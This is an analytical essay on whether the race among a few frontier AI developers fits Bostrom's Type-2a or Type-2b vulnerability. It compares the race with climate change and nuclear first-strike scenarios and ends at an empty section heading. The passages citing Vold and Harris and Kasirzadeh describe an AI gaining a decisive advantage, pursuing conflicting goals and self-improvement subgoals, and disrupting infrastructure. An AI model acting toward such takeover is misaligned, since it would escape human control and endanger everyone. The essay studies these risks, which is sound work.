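# Is a race among a few frontier AI developers a Type-2a or a Type-2b vulnerability?

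## Bostrom's four types of vulnerability and where he put the AI race

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. About five American companies do this. *四位掌权者，四种命运*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese trade publication TMTPost, profiles OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as the four giants of the American industry. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, a 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, has Meta in place of xAI. The newspaper counted 12 proprietary models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, which brought their total for the year to 44.

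Many employees of these companies think the competition is dangerous. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" rules out a unilateral slowdown. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

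Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sorts the ways a new technology could devastate civilization by who could cause the harm and why they would. Two of its categories might fit the AI race. Type-2a covers powerful actors who could devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Type-2b covers cases where a great many actors each do a little harm that adds up to devastation. Bostrom classed the race as Type-2a, and five large companies building what may become the most powerful technology in history do seem like powerful actors. But the race also resembles Type-2b, for which Bostrom's model is carbon emissions. An engineer who says her company's restraint would change little while the others continue is reasoning much as a motorist might about emissions. The classification has practical consequences because Bostrom matched different remedies to different types.

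### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions), and some have been gray (moderately harmful ones and mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful or wise about technology.

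The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its more exact form, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

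- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems and protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
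- Actors have a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them act to a large degree from perceived self-interest, such as money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "anarchy" more broadly than scholars of international relations, who mean the lack of a government above states. He treats anarchy as a matter of degree and includes gaps in governance within states. Even highly functional states fail to prevent every murder on their territory, and such failures would matter far more if individuals had much greater destructive power. He calls the world "stabilized" against a vulnerability once governance has changed enough that the vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe.

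Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than a billion people. It is also more than double the share of the world's population killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. Bostrom compares the economic threshold with the Great Depression, which cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most. The world economy made up most of that loss in a few years.

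Bostrom set the bar below human extinction, though he also defines a variant of the hypothesis, the x-VWH, for existential catastrophes. He did so because he wanted to know when the consequences of leaving governance as it is would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. People who value living in a sovereign state might still accept a world government if the alternative were a nuclear holocaust that left survivors. A disaster caused by the AI race therefore need not kill everyone, or permanently disempower humanity, to fall under the typology.

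Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### The four types

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, which turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose instead that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and some glass. Hundreds of people who had never met would probably each destroy a city, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity or for extortion, so no single person would have to destroy civilization alone.

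The easier a weapon is to make and use, the less destructive it has to be to create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the world might not have a Type-1 vulnerability. It would have one if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release.

A Type-2a vulnerability exists when technology gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilization and, as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, they have incentives to use it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that each could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could expect to find and sink all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, nuclear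 weapons are easier to destroy on the ground and missile launches are very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then survive relatively unscathed, or might at least believe it would, and mutual fear could push both towards all-out war.

In this scenario, bombs are as hard to make as they were in reality, and only large, technologically advanced states have them, but the reward for using them has changed. Bostrom also considers a version in which aggression brings positive gains, perhaps because new manufacturing or energy technology has made physical resources more worth seizing. He sets no minimum strength for the incentive in his definition, but a weak one would presumably not be enough, since the hypothesis as a whole concerns capabilities that make devastation extremely likely.

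In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have incentives to take some slightly damaging action, and the combined effect is devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so emissions that would in reality produce about 3°C of warming produce 15°C or 20°C. No single car or power station would matter much, but the total would threaten civilization. Bostrom describes these actors as "individually insignificant", and this is how he distinguishes Type-2b from Type-2a. An actor able to take an action destructive enough to devastate civilization exists in "safe first strike", but need not exist in "worse global warming".

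Type-0 covers technologies with a hidden risk, where the default outcome of discovery is inadvertent devastation. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment unexpectedly starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found it negligible, though Bostrom notes that an analysis can contain a hidden flaw. He cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for which American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

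Bostrom uses "inadvertent" more narrowly than "unintended". The disaster must come from bad luck rather than coordination failure. In a Type-0 case, the key actors would have gone ahead even if well coordinated, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

The distinction matters for any technology that might cause an accident during a race, and Bostrom explains it with a variation on the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Suppose the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending life on Earth, and ten more years of study would have resolved the doubt. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted the world to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have tested the bomb anyway. Bostrom classes this case as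 Type-2a, even though nobody in it wants the atmosphere to burn, because the strategic situation gave the actors reason to proceed despite a known risk.

### What Types 2a and 2b have in common

Types 2a and 2b share a number because, in both, the people able to do damage face incentives that would lead a wide range of normally motivated actors to do it. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of those able to drive a car or cut down a few trees chose to do so. Similarly, a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would be less alarming if only one in a million actors in that position would choose to launch one. The danger grows when ordinary motives, such as the wish to pre-empt an enemy's attack, favour launching.

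A Type-1 vulnerability depends on a rarer motive, since only someone with very unusual values would make great personal sacrifices to blow up a city or release a doomsday pathogen. The danger comes from the spread of the capability, because if enough people have it, at least a few will also have the motive.

Bostrom thinks even a small incentive could be enough to create a Type-2b vulnerability. He imagines a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people, and points to how little most people give to global charity.

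By this test the AI race is some kind of Type-2 vulnerability. The petitioners work for the companies whose race they want to slow, and they attribute the race to competition. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems "absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People in a race have some interest in seeming reluctant, so their statements are weak evidence of how hard they would find it to stop. The statements are better evidence that the race does not depend on anyone wanting to destroy civilization. Profit, status and fear of a less careful rival are enough to explain it.

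AI could also produce a vulnerability closer to Type-1 under other conditions. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* considers what would happen if individuals gained access to far more computing power and unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI) were much easier to build than safe AGI. A great many people could then create a dangerous system, whether or not they meant harm. The post contrasts this with incentive failures among a small number of actors, such as arms races, which its author suspects receive more attention. Bostrom's types therefore apply to particular situations rather than to AI as a whole.

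### Where Bostrom put the race

In endnote 29 of his paper, attached to the story of the 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, Bostrom writes that a real-world version of "this kind of Type-2a vulnerability" could arise in a race to develop machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In unfavourable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. The harm is a risk externality, a chance of catastrophe that the developer imposes on everyone else. Bostrom supports this by citing *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of such a race that he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman.

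*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also uses the label "Type 2a" for unsafe AI development races, but as part of a separate typology where "Type 2b" means the economic displacement of humans.

In the main text of his paper, in the section on global governance, Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that might one day create a "safe first strike" problem among states, along with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and vast swarms of killer drones. Another endnote mentions AI among the advances that already threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. These passages concern states that might deliberately use a technology destructively, whereas endnote 29 concerns a developer that would much prefer its AI to be safe. Bostrom puts both cases under Type-2a,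 but an argument for one placement does not automatically support the other.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) later developed the version about states. It starts from two assumptions that might motivate the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. On the same assumptions, each state would see a rival's project as an existential threat that justifies espionage or military intervention. A state could then avoid a serious risk of great-power war only if its adversaries did not understand what superintelligence was worth, if it could keep its project secret, or if its adversaries believed they could still win. According to the paper, these exceptions offer little reassurance, because the first contradicts the assumption that states know the stakes, the scale of the work probably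 makes secrecy impossible, and the third requires a close race in which victory is not assured.

Whether superintelligence would make a first strike safe is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart such a strike even if the attacker had superintelligent AI, and others' view that espionage would soon erase any lead. It adds that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis. This is consistent with Bostrom's nuclear example, in which an attacker needs only to believe that it would survive.

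Endnote 29 shows how Bostrom used his terms in 2019, but it does not show that the classification is right. He gives the race two sentences, both in the conditional, and does not compare how well Type-2a and Type-2b describe it. He also does not apply the distinction between the two types quite consistently. Another endnote describes a situation in which several regimes each harm their own population and reach the devastation threshold only jointly. He calls this a "special case" of Type-2a, although no single regime need be able to devastate civilization, and he had described the actors in "worse global warming", his Type-2b example, in the same way.

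## Whether frontier developers are "a great many actors"

A Type-2b vulnerability requires a great many actors. Bostrom never gives a minimum, but his examples suggest a number on the scale of the world's population. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, so on a simple count of companies, the AI race is not Type-2b.

Companies are less obviously the right thing to count. A few dozen companies produce most of the world's fossil fuels, yet global warming is the model example of a Type-2b vulnerability. A supporter of the Type-2b reading of the AI race could say that AI developers, like oil companies, are only the visible part of something much larger.

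### How many actors Bostrom had in mind

Bostrom calls the actors in a Type-2b case "individually insignificant" and, when discussing surveillance, "a mass of independent actors". He also thinks the incentives behind a Type-2b vulnerability must motivate "a substantial fraction of the world population", and suggests economic gain as the best example of such a widespread motive.

In his thought experiment, a private action saves people a fraction of their income but causes devastation if half the world, or about four billion people, takes it. Each person therefore contributes about one four-billionth of the damage needed. If X* is the saving at which half the population takes the action, any technology that offers a private saving above X* leads to devastation.

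Bostrom concedes in an endnote that X* could be higher than his guess of less than 1 per cent, because people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a global harm than to contribute to a global good. But he doubts that greater altruism would help much, because doubling X* from 1 per cent to 2 per cent would prevent devastation only if the private saving fell between those two figures.

This reasoning depends on the size of the population. With billions of people, only the distribution of their preferences matters, and a billion could take the action without crossing the threshold. If there were five actors and the threshold were still half, the third to take the action would cross it, and it would matter a great deal who that was and what the other four thought of it. Bostrom considers the attitudes of particular actors in this way when he discusses Type-2a. He thinks it could be very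 helpful if even a few powerful states became more peace-loving, and that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

He also tolerates exceptions in the "worse global warming" scenario, because dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up and a few polluters can go unregulated. An agreement among five AI developers would achieve little if it failed to restrain two of them.

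Bostrom says the set of empowered actors in Type-2a is "much smaller". It typically consists of states, perhaps with "a few especially powerful non-state actors", and might be just two superpowers or a handful of states. AI companies fit this description well. *civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of the typology, lists Google and Facebook alongside the United States and China as examples of powerful actors.

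However, Type-2a requires only that powerful actors have the ability and the incentive to devastate civilization, regardless of how many such actors there are. Showing that AI developers are few therefore counts against Type-2b but doesn't establish Type-2a.

Bostrom's conclusion contrasts "a few powerful state actors" with "a large number of weak actors", which leaves out two combinations of number and power. The first is many powerful actors with ordinary incentives to do harm, as there might be if millions of people could make a doomsday weapon and each stood to profit from using it. The definition of Type-2a would probably cover them, since it sets no upper limit on the number of actors. The second is a few actors who are each too weak to devastate civilization but could do it together. Neither definition clearly covers them, and AI developers might be in this position if none could cause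 a catastrophe alone.

### Counting climate change and CFCs

The number of actors responsible for global warming depends on who counts as an actor. If everyone who drives, heats a home or uses electricity from a coal plant counts, there are billions. Bostrom mostly counts this way, writing of people who can drive cars or chop down a few trees. He also considers states that free-ride on others' efforts to cut emissions, and there are just under 200 states. If we count producers instead, the number is smaller still.

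InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes emissions to the companies that produce oil, gas, coal and cement. In 2024, 166 active producers accounted for 80 per cent of global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, and 32 of them accounted for more than half. The number needed to reach half was 36 in 2023 and 38 five years earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*.

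Part of that fall comes from mergers. When one company buys another, InfluenceMap assigns the acquired company's past production to the buyer, so the number of actors can drop without anyone burning less fuel. Global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. The historical figures also depend on what InfluenceMap counts as one producer. It counts the Soviet Union as one producer until 1991, which makes the Soviet Union the largest in the historical ranking, and counts individual companies after that. It still counts the whole Chinese cement industry as one producer.

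The number falls well below 32 if a state and the companies it owns count as one actor. All ten of the largest producers in 2024 were wholly or mostly state-owned, and state-owned companies together accounted for more than half of global fossil emissions. A few states can also block the rest. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, an EU-led coalition of over 80 countries proposed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but it failed because countries such as Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India strongly opposed it.

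Does this mean global warming was never a good example of Type-2b? The large producers are certainly significant on their own. InfluenceMap cites a 2025 study by Quilcaille and colleagues, which found that emissions from any one of the 14 largest companies were enough to cause more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

But there are still billions of emitters alongside the few large producers. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions that InfluenceMap tracks come from customers burning the fuel these companies sell. Drivers and households release the gas themselves, have everyday reasons to do so, and each add very little, which is enough to meet the definition of Type-2b.

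Treating producers as the actors would not make global warming a clear case of Type-2a either. Saudi Aramco, the largest producer in 2024, accounted for 4.28 per cent of global fossil carbon dioxide emissions. If producers were the only actors, global warming would belong with the cases in which a small group of actors can reach the threshold only together.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder case. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used them until the Montreal Protocol phased them out for destroying the ozone layer. CFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, and Bostrom uses them in an endnote to make his "worse global warming" scenario more realistic. He notes that if the climate were as sensitive to carbon dioxide as his main scenario assumes, human civilization could probably never have arisen, because past concentrations were about ten times today's. CFCs avoid this problem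 because they barely occur in nature, so he imagines a world in which industry found far more uses for them, with dramatic and delayed effects on the climate.

Vast numbers of people used products containing CFCs, while a much smaller number of chemical companies made the CFCs. Who did the damage is less clear than with petrol. A spray can releases its CFCs when someone presses the button, but a refrigerator may hold them for years until it leaks or someone scraps it, and the manufacturers produced all of them. One could reasonably describe the manufacturers as the damaging actors. Bostrom nevertheless offers CFCs as a variant of his Type-2b example and does not mention the manufacturers. He may not have thought about them, since this is a passing remark in an endnote. Still, it would be odd to read his definition as excluding a case he chose himself because a few companies dominated the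 industry.

It would not be much use to count every organisation that has some influence over an outcome.

A better procedure is to identify the action that does the damage and then count the people or organisations that independently decide whether to take it. For global warming, the action is burning fuel, and billions of people decide whether to do it.

### Counting the AI race

In late 2026, the American companies at or near the highest AI capability yet reached are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, though TMTPost and Amar Ujala each leave out one of the last two. A stricter criterion would also require a company to explicitly aim to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as examples of companies with this aim.

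A looser criterion would include fast followers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their models as open weights that anyone can download and run. The number of followers to include depends on how far behind the leaders a developer can be and still affect their decisions. Even a generous cutoff would probably give a total of about a dozen developers.

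Other descriptions of the race involve a similar number of racers or fewer. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* refers to "a handful of massive private companies". The unsafe development race that Critch and Krueger describe has two teams. *The Manhattan Trap* is about states, with the United States and China as the two main racers.

The number of companies could also fall while the number of states stayed the same. Barnett and Scher consider several scenarios, including a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and tries to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Five American competitors might then become one, although the race with China would continue.

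The companies that supply frontier developers are also few. Nvidia designs a large share of the advanced chips and TSMC manufactures them, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the cloud capacity. Google belongs to several of these groups because it trains frontier models, designs chips, rents out computing power and has invested in Anthropic.

Frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which also helps explain why there are so few developers. Barnett and Scher warn that this requirement could change. If it did, and thousands of groups could train such models, they might count as "a great many actors". But the result could resemble the AI Impacts scenario of widely available dangerous AI, which is closer to Type-1 than to Type-2b because each actor would still be significant individually.

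Only the developers' employees, investors and customers are numerous. More than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", so the leading companies' staff number at least in the thousands. Millions of people own shares in Google and Meta, either directly or through pension funds. Many businesses buy access to the models, and hundreds of millions of people use them.

| What one counts | Global warming | The AI race |
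|---|---|---|
| States | Just under 200 | Two main rivals |
| Producers or developers | 32 for over half of emissions | About five, or perhaps a dozen with followers |
| Customers | Billions | Hundreds of millions |
| Who takes the damaging action | Mostly customers, by burning fuel | Developers, by training and launching unsafe systems |

In both cases a small industry serves an enormous number of customers. The cases differ in the last row because drivers burn the petrol themselves, while people who pay for a chatbot do not train its successor or decide to launch it before it is safe.

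### The case for Type-2b

No author appears to have classified racing among frontier developers as Type-2b, though some come close, so testing the idea requires reconstructing the argument for it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the AI race as a coordination failure among "numerous sophisticated actors", but adds that any of them might achieve a breakthrough. Each actor is therefore individually significant. The paper also argues that an actor who expects to win might rationally prefer the race to cooperation, because the first to build advanced AI could gain a decisive advantage. Drivers contribute to global warming, but none can hope to gain a comparable advantage by emitting the most.

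*AI Safety in a Vulnerable World*, which applies Bostrom's hypothesis to AI, is further from a Type-2b reading. It emphasises that one apocalyptic actor with the right technology might be enough to end civilization, as might actors who merely accept the risk of destroying each other.

The best argument for Type-2b probably starts with the investors, customers and skilled staff without whom frontier developers could not keep building larger models. Each of these people has an ordinary reason to take part. The investor wants a return, the engineer wants an interesting and well-paid job, and the customer wants to save time. An office worker whose subscription saves her the equivalent of 1 per cent of her income faces roughly the temptation in Bostrom's thought experiment. The developers would not notice if she cancelled it, but the race would stop if all the customers, investors and staff withdrew.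 On this view, the companies merely do what a great many insignificant actors pay them to do.

Customers and investors do strengthen the incentives to race, and a large enough boycott would weaken them. But the argument would also turn Bostrom's clearest Type-2a cases into Type-2b. He cites an estimate that the United States alone spent 9.3 trillion dollars, at 2018 prices, on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. Millions of taxpayers provided that money, and a great many people worked in the laboratories, factories and armed forces. He also notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes and conscript soldiers. Yet he counts the states as the actors, because they decide whether to attack.

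AI customers take part voluntarily, whereas taxpayers and conscripts have no choice, but this difference is not enough to make the AI race a Type-2b vulnerability. Type-2b does require incentives, and the threat of prison is a different kind of incentive from a useful product. However, the employees and shareholders of arms manufacturers also take part voluntarily, and nobody would conclude from this that "safe first strike" is Type-2b.

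The more important difference between AI customers and drivers is that a customer's subscription fee becomes dangerous only if a company decides to spend it on a dangerous system. Carbon dioxide from a car warms the planet whether or not anyone makes a further decision. Customers make the dangerous choice more profitable, but the company still makes that choice, and it could spend the same money on safety research, smaller models or dividends.

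Staff are more directly involved, since they write the code and run the training, but an individual engineer may well feel as powerless as a driver. Bostrom thinks that people who say someone else will build a technology anyway tend to overlook their own effect on its timing, and that even a month's delay could matter in some scenarios. Feeling powerless also does not distinguish Type-2b from Type-2a, since he writes that one actor's decision to be more cautious "may not help much" in a Type-2a case and would do "basically nothing" in a Type-2b case.

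Engineers also decide less independently than drivers do, because they work under common management on systems that one organisation owns and launches. Bostrom treats people inside such organisations as parts of a larger actor, even when they have more power than an engineer. He mentions Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for much of the Cold War, the United States delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down its chain of command, and adds that still more officers had the physical ability to launch them. He nevertheless describes nuclear weapons as a capability that a handful of states possess.

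A different harm may fit Type-2b better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines how incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and states, even without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labour and thinking. Millions of employers, officials and consumers could each decide to replace a person with an AI system, for good private reasons and with a tiny effect on the whole. If the combined effect were bad enough to count as devastation, it would fit the definition of Type-2b well.

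That would not show that the race among developers is Type-2b. The actors in this scenario are the people who adopt AI, and the damaging action is handing over work and decisions to it. Developers could create this problem without racing, by selling useful systems at a steady pace, and a race could end in catastrophe before most employers had replaced anyone. The two dangers are related, since competition between developers probably speeds up adoption. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats both as parts of an "AI race", in which competition compels actors to deploy unsafe AIs or to cede control to them. With Bostrom's types it makes more sense to separate them, because only a handful of companies can deploy an unsafe frontier model, while almost any organisation can cede control.

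### Many acts by a few companies

The other argument for Type-2b is that the developers, though few, do a great many things. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released 44 proprietary models in 2026 by Amar Ujala's count, and each release involves many training runs and tests. Perhaps each of these acts adds a little danger, much as each car journey adds a little carbon dioxide.

Bostrom's definition of Type-2b refers, with good reason, to a great many actors rather than a great many acts. Suppose a single company owned every car and power station in the world of "worse global warming". The number of journeys and the carbon dioxide emitted could be the same, but the company would see the whole effect of its choices and could end it with one decision, without needing anyone else to cooperate. The company would also have the power to devastate civilization by itself, which is the distinguishing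 feature of Type-2a.

Grouping many acts under a few actors also makes each actor more significant. Suppose, for illustration, that every release carried an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 44 releases would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁴, or about 36 per cent. If the four companies had made 11 releases each, each company would have imposed a risk of 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10 per cent, on the rest of the world. A company that imposes a risk that large is very different from a driver, even if each of its releases adds only a little to the total.

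## Whether one developer can cause the catastrophe alone

Type-2a and Type-2b differ more clearly in how much harm one actor can do than in how many actors are involved, since neither definition gives a number. In "safe first strike", a single state's attack is enough to devastate civilization, whereas in "worse global warming", no one person's emissions could endanger everyone else.

### How many actors it takes

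Let n be the number of actors able to take the dangerous action, and let k be the smallest number whose combined actions would cause devastation. In the thought experiment about a private saving that becomes disastrous if half the world takes it, n is about 8.2 billion and k is half of that. In "safe first strike", n might be two, and k is one.

| Scenario | n | k |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Two, or a handful | 1 |
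| Disastrous private saving (Type-2b) | About 8.2 billion | About 4.1 billion |
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | Almost everyone | Hundreds |
| Pathogen that kills billions after one release (Type-1) | Many small teams | 1 |

These numbers do not separate all of Bostrom's types. The pathogen has the same k as a nuclear first strike, but it belongs in Type-1 because ordinary people have no reason to release it. In Type-2, the actors always have ordinary reasons to do damage, and k is the main difference between Type-2a and Type-2b.

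Small changes in k have large effects. Suppose each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of acting dangerously, and they decide independently. If one is enough to cause devastation (k = 1), the chance of it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If it takes three (k = 3), the chance is about 6 per cent, and if it takes all five (k = 5), it is 0.03 per cent. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. But even then, k determines how many of the n developers must abstain to rule out devastation. That number is n − k + 1, which is all five when k is 1 and only three when k is 3.

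### The argument for Type-2a

Endnote 29 does not spell out an argument, but the reasoning behind it seems to have three premises:

1. At some level of technology, a frontier developer will be able to launch a system that may devastate civilization, without help from any other developer.
2. Competition gives ordinarily motivated people reasons to launch such a system before it is safe.
3. A chance of devastation counts as a civilization-devastating harm.

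If all three are true, the race is a Type-2a vulnerability in which k is 1.

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, set out an argument that would support the premise about ability. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence and might then be unable to control it. Its goals might conflict with human values, because a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals. Almost any intelligent system is also likely to adopt certain subgoals that serve its other goals, such as improving itself, and some of these could harm people. It is therefore possible to build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

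This argument does not require a second system or developer. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of danger "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In her account, a single superintelligence disrupts one part of the world's infrastructure, the disruption spreads quickly because the parts are closely connected, and nothing counteracts it strongly enough to stop it.

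The argument establishes only a possibility, and some of its steps are open to doubt. In the version that Vold and Harris examine most closely, an AI gains its advantage by repeatedly improving itself. They report that Yoshua Bengio speculates that all forms of intelligence may run into a "wall-of-complexity", and that David Chalmers suggests a system might not find further improvement worthwhile or might lack the resources for it. But the race could be Type-2a even if AI never threatened humanity's existence, because the threshold for devastation is well short of extinction.

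The premise about incentives needs less defence, since the motives behind the race are ordinary. The people who decide to launch would also bear very little of the risk. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees creates a 1 per cent chance of an event that kills 15 per cent of people everywhere. On average, seven or eight of its employees would die, along with more than 12 million other people.

### Castle Bravissimo

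The least obvious premise is that a chance of devastation counts as a devastating harm. Bostrom supports it with a case he calls "Castle Bravissimo", after the Castle Bravo test, in which American scientists badly underestimated a bomb's yield because of an error about lithium. In his original version, a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, and this is as easy to overlook as the lithium error was. The first nuclear test, Trinity, then ends all life on Earth in 1945.

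Nobody knows about the danger in the original version. In the revised version, which is the one that matters for AI, the Manhattan Project's leaders know of a 1 per cent risk but fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom concludes that the revised version fits Type-2a, except that the harm is "probabilistic".

Bostrom has to loosen his definition slightly to reach this conclusion, because the project's leaders have no incentive to burn the atmosphere. They have an incentive to test a bomb, and burning the atmosphere is a possible side effect. He therefore describes them as having incentives to use nuclear technology in ways that produce such harms, which in this case "take the form of risk externalities".

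The looser version seems reasonable. Even a deliberate nuclear attack might fail to devastate civilization, because missiles can malfunction and the effects on the climate are uncertain. It would be odd to exclude "safe first strike" from Type-2a if it had only a 50 per cent chance of ending in devastation. So uncertainty alone cannot disqualify a case, although a very small probability of devastation might.

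The real history was less clear-cut than the thought experiment. The report that Robert Oppenheimer commissioned found it unreasonable to expect the atmosphere to ignite, but it also called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Hitler may have been less reckless than the Americans feared. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg seems to have discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, which may have further reduced Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

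Germany had also surrendered by the time of the Trinity test. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, but continued after the surrender. If the 1 per cent risk had been real, they would have taken it after their main reason for doing so was gone. AI developers could likewise race against a rival who is more cautious than they think, or continue racing after the rival has fallen behind.

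### What counts as slight damage

Each actor in a Type-2b vulnerability does slight damage. Someone might argue that a developer who imposes a 1 per cent risk also does only slight damage, because most likely nobody will die.

But even a small chance of catastrophe can mean many expected deaths. Fifteen per cent of 8.2 billion people is 1.23 billion, so a 1 per cent chance of killing that many amounts to 12.3 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 1,230. This product of probability and consequences is one of four common meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh distinguishes.

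A typical car, by comparison, emits a few tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a ten-billionth of the nearly 40 billion tonnes that the world's fossil fuels emit. If global warming killed 1.23 billion people and we divided the deaths in proportion to emissions, one driver's share would be about a tenth of a death, which makes the developer's gamble around 100 million times worse.

Philosophers disagree about how to assess very small contributions to a harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who together cause agony by each pressing a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly, even if nobody can feel the difference he makes, because his act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Shelly Kagan argued in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that such cases really involve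 thresholds, where most contributions make no difference but some contribution triggers a large harm, and no contributor knows in advance whether theirs will be the one that does.

Kagan's approach suits the case of the disastrous private saving because that case has an explicit threshold. Suppose the number of other people who take the action is equally likely to be anything from zero to the whole population. Each person then has a one in 8.2 billion chance of being the one who crosses the threshold, and 1.23 billion people die if she does, so her action causes 0.15 expected deaths. That is a lot to risk to save 1 per cent of her income. The damage in a Type-2b case can therefore be slight compared with devastation and still matter morally.

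The person who saves money and the AI developer both take a small chance of devastating civilization. The developer's chance is larger, but the two cases also differ in k. The saver's action can cross the threshold only if about 4.1 billion other people have already acted, so k is very large. For the developer, k is 1, because an unsafe launch could be disastrous even if every rival had shut down the day before.

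The figure of 12.3 million expected deaths is not enough to establish that the race is Type-2a, because it is only a hundredth of the threshold for devastation. It does count against Type-2b, since damage on that scale isn't slight. The race fits Type-2a only if a single launch could cause 1.23 billion deaths or something equally bad.

### Is one gamble "extremely likely" to end in devastation?

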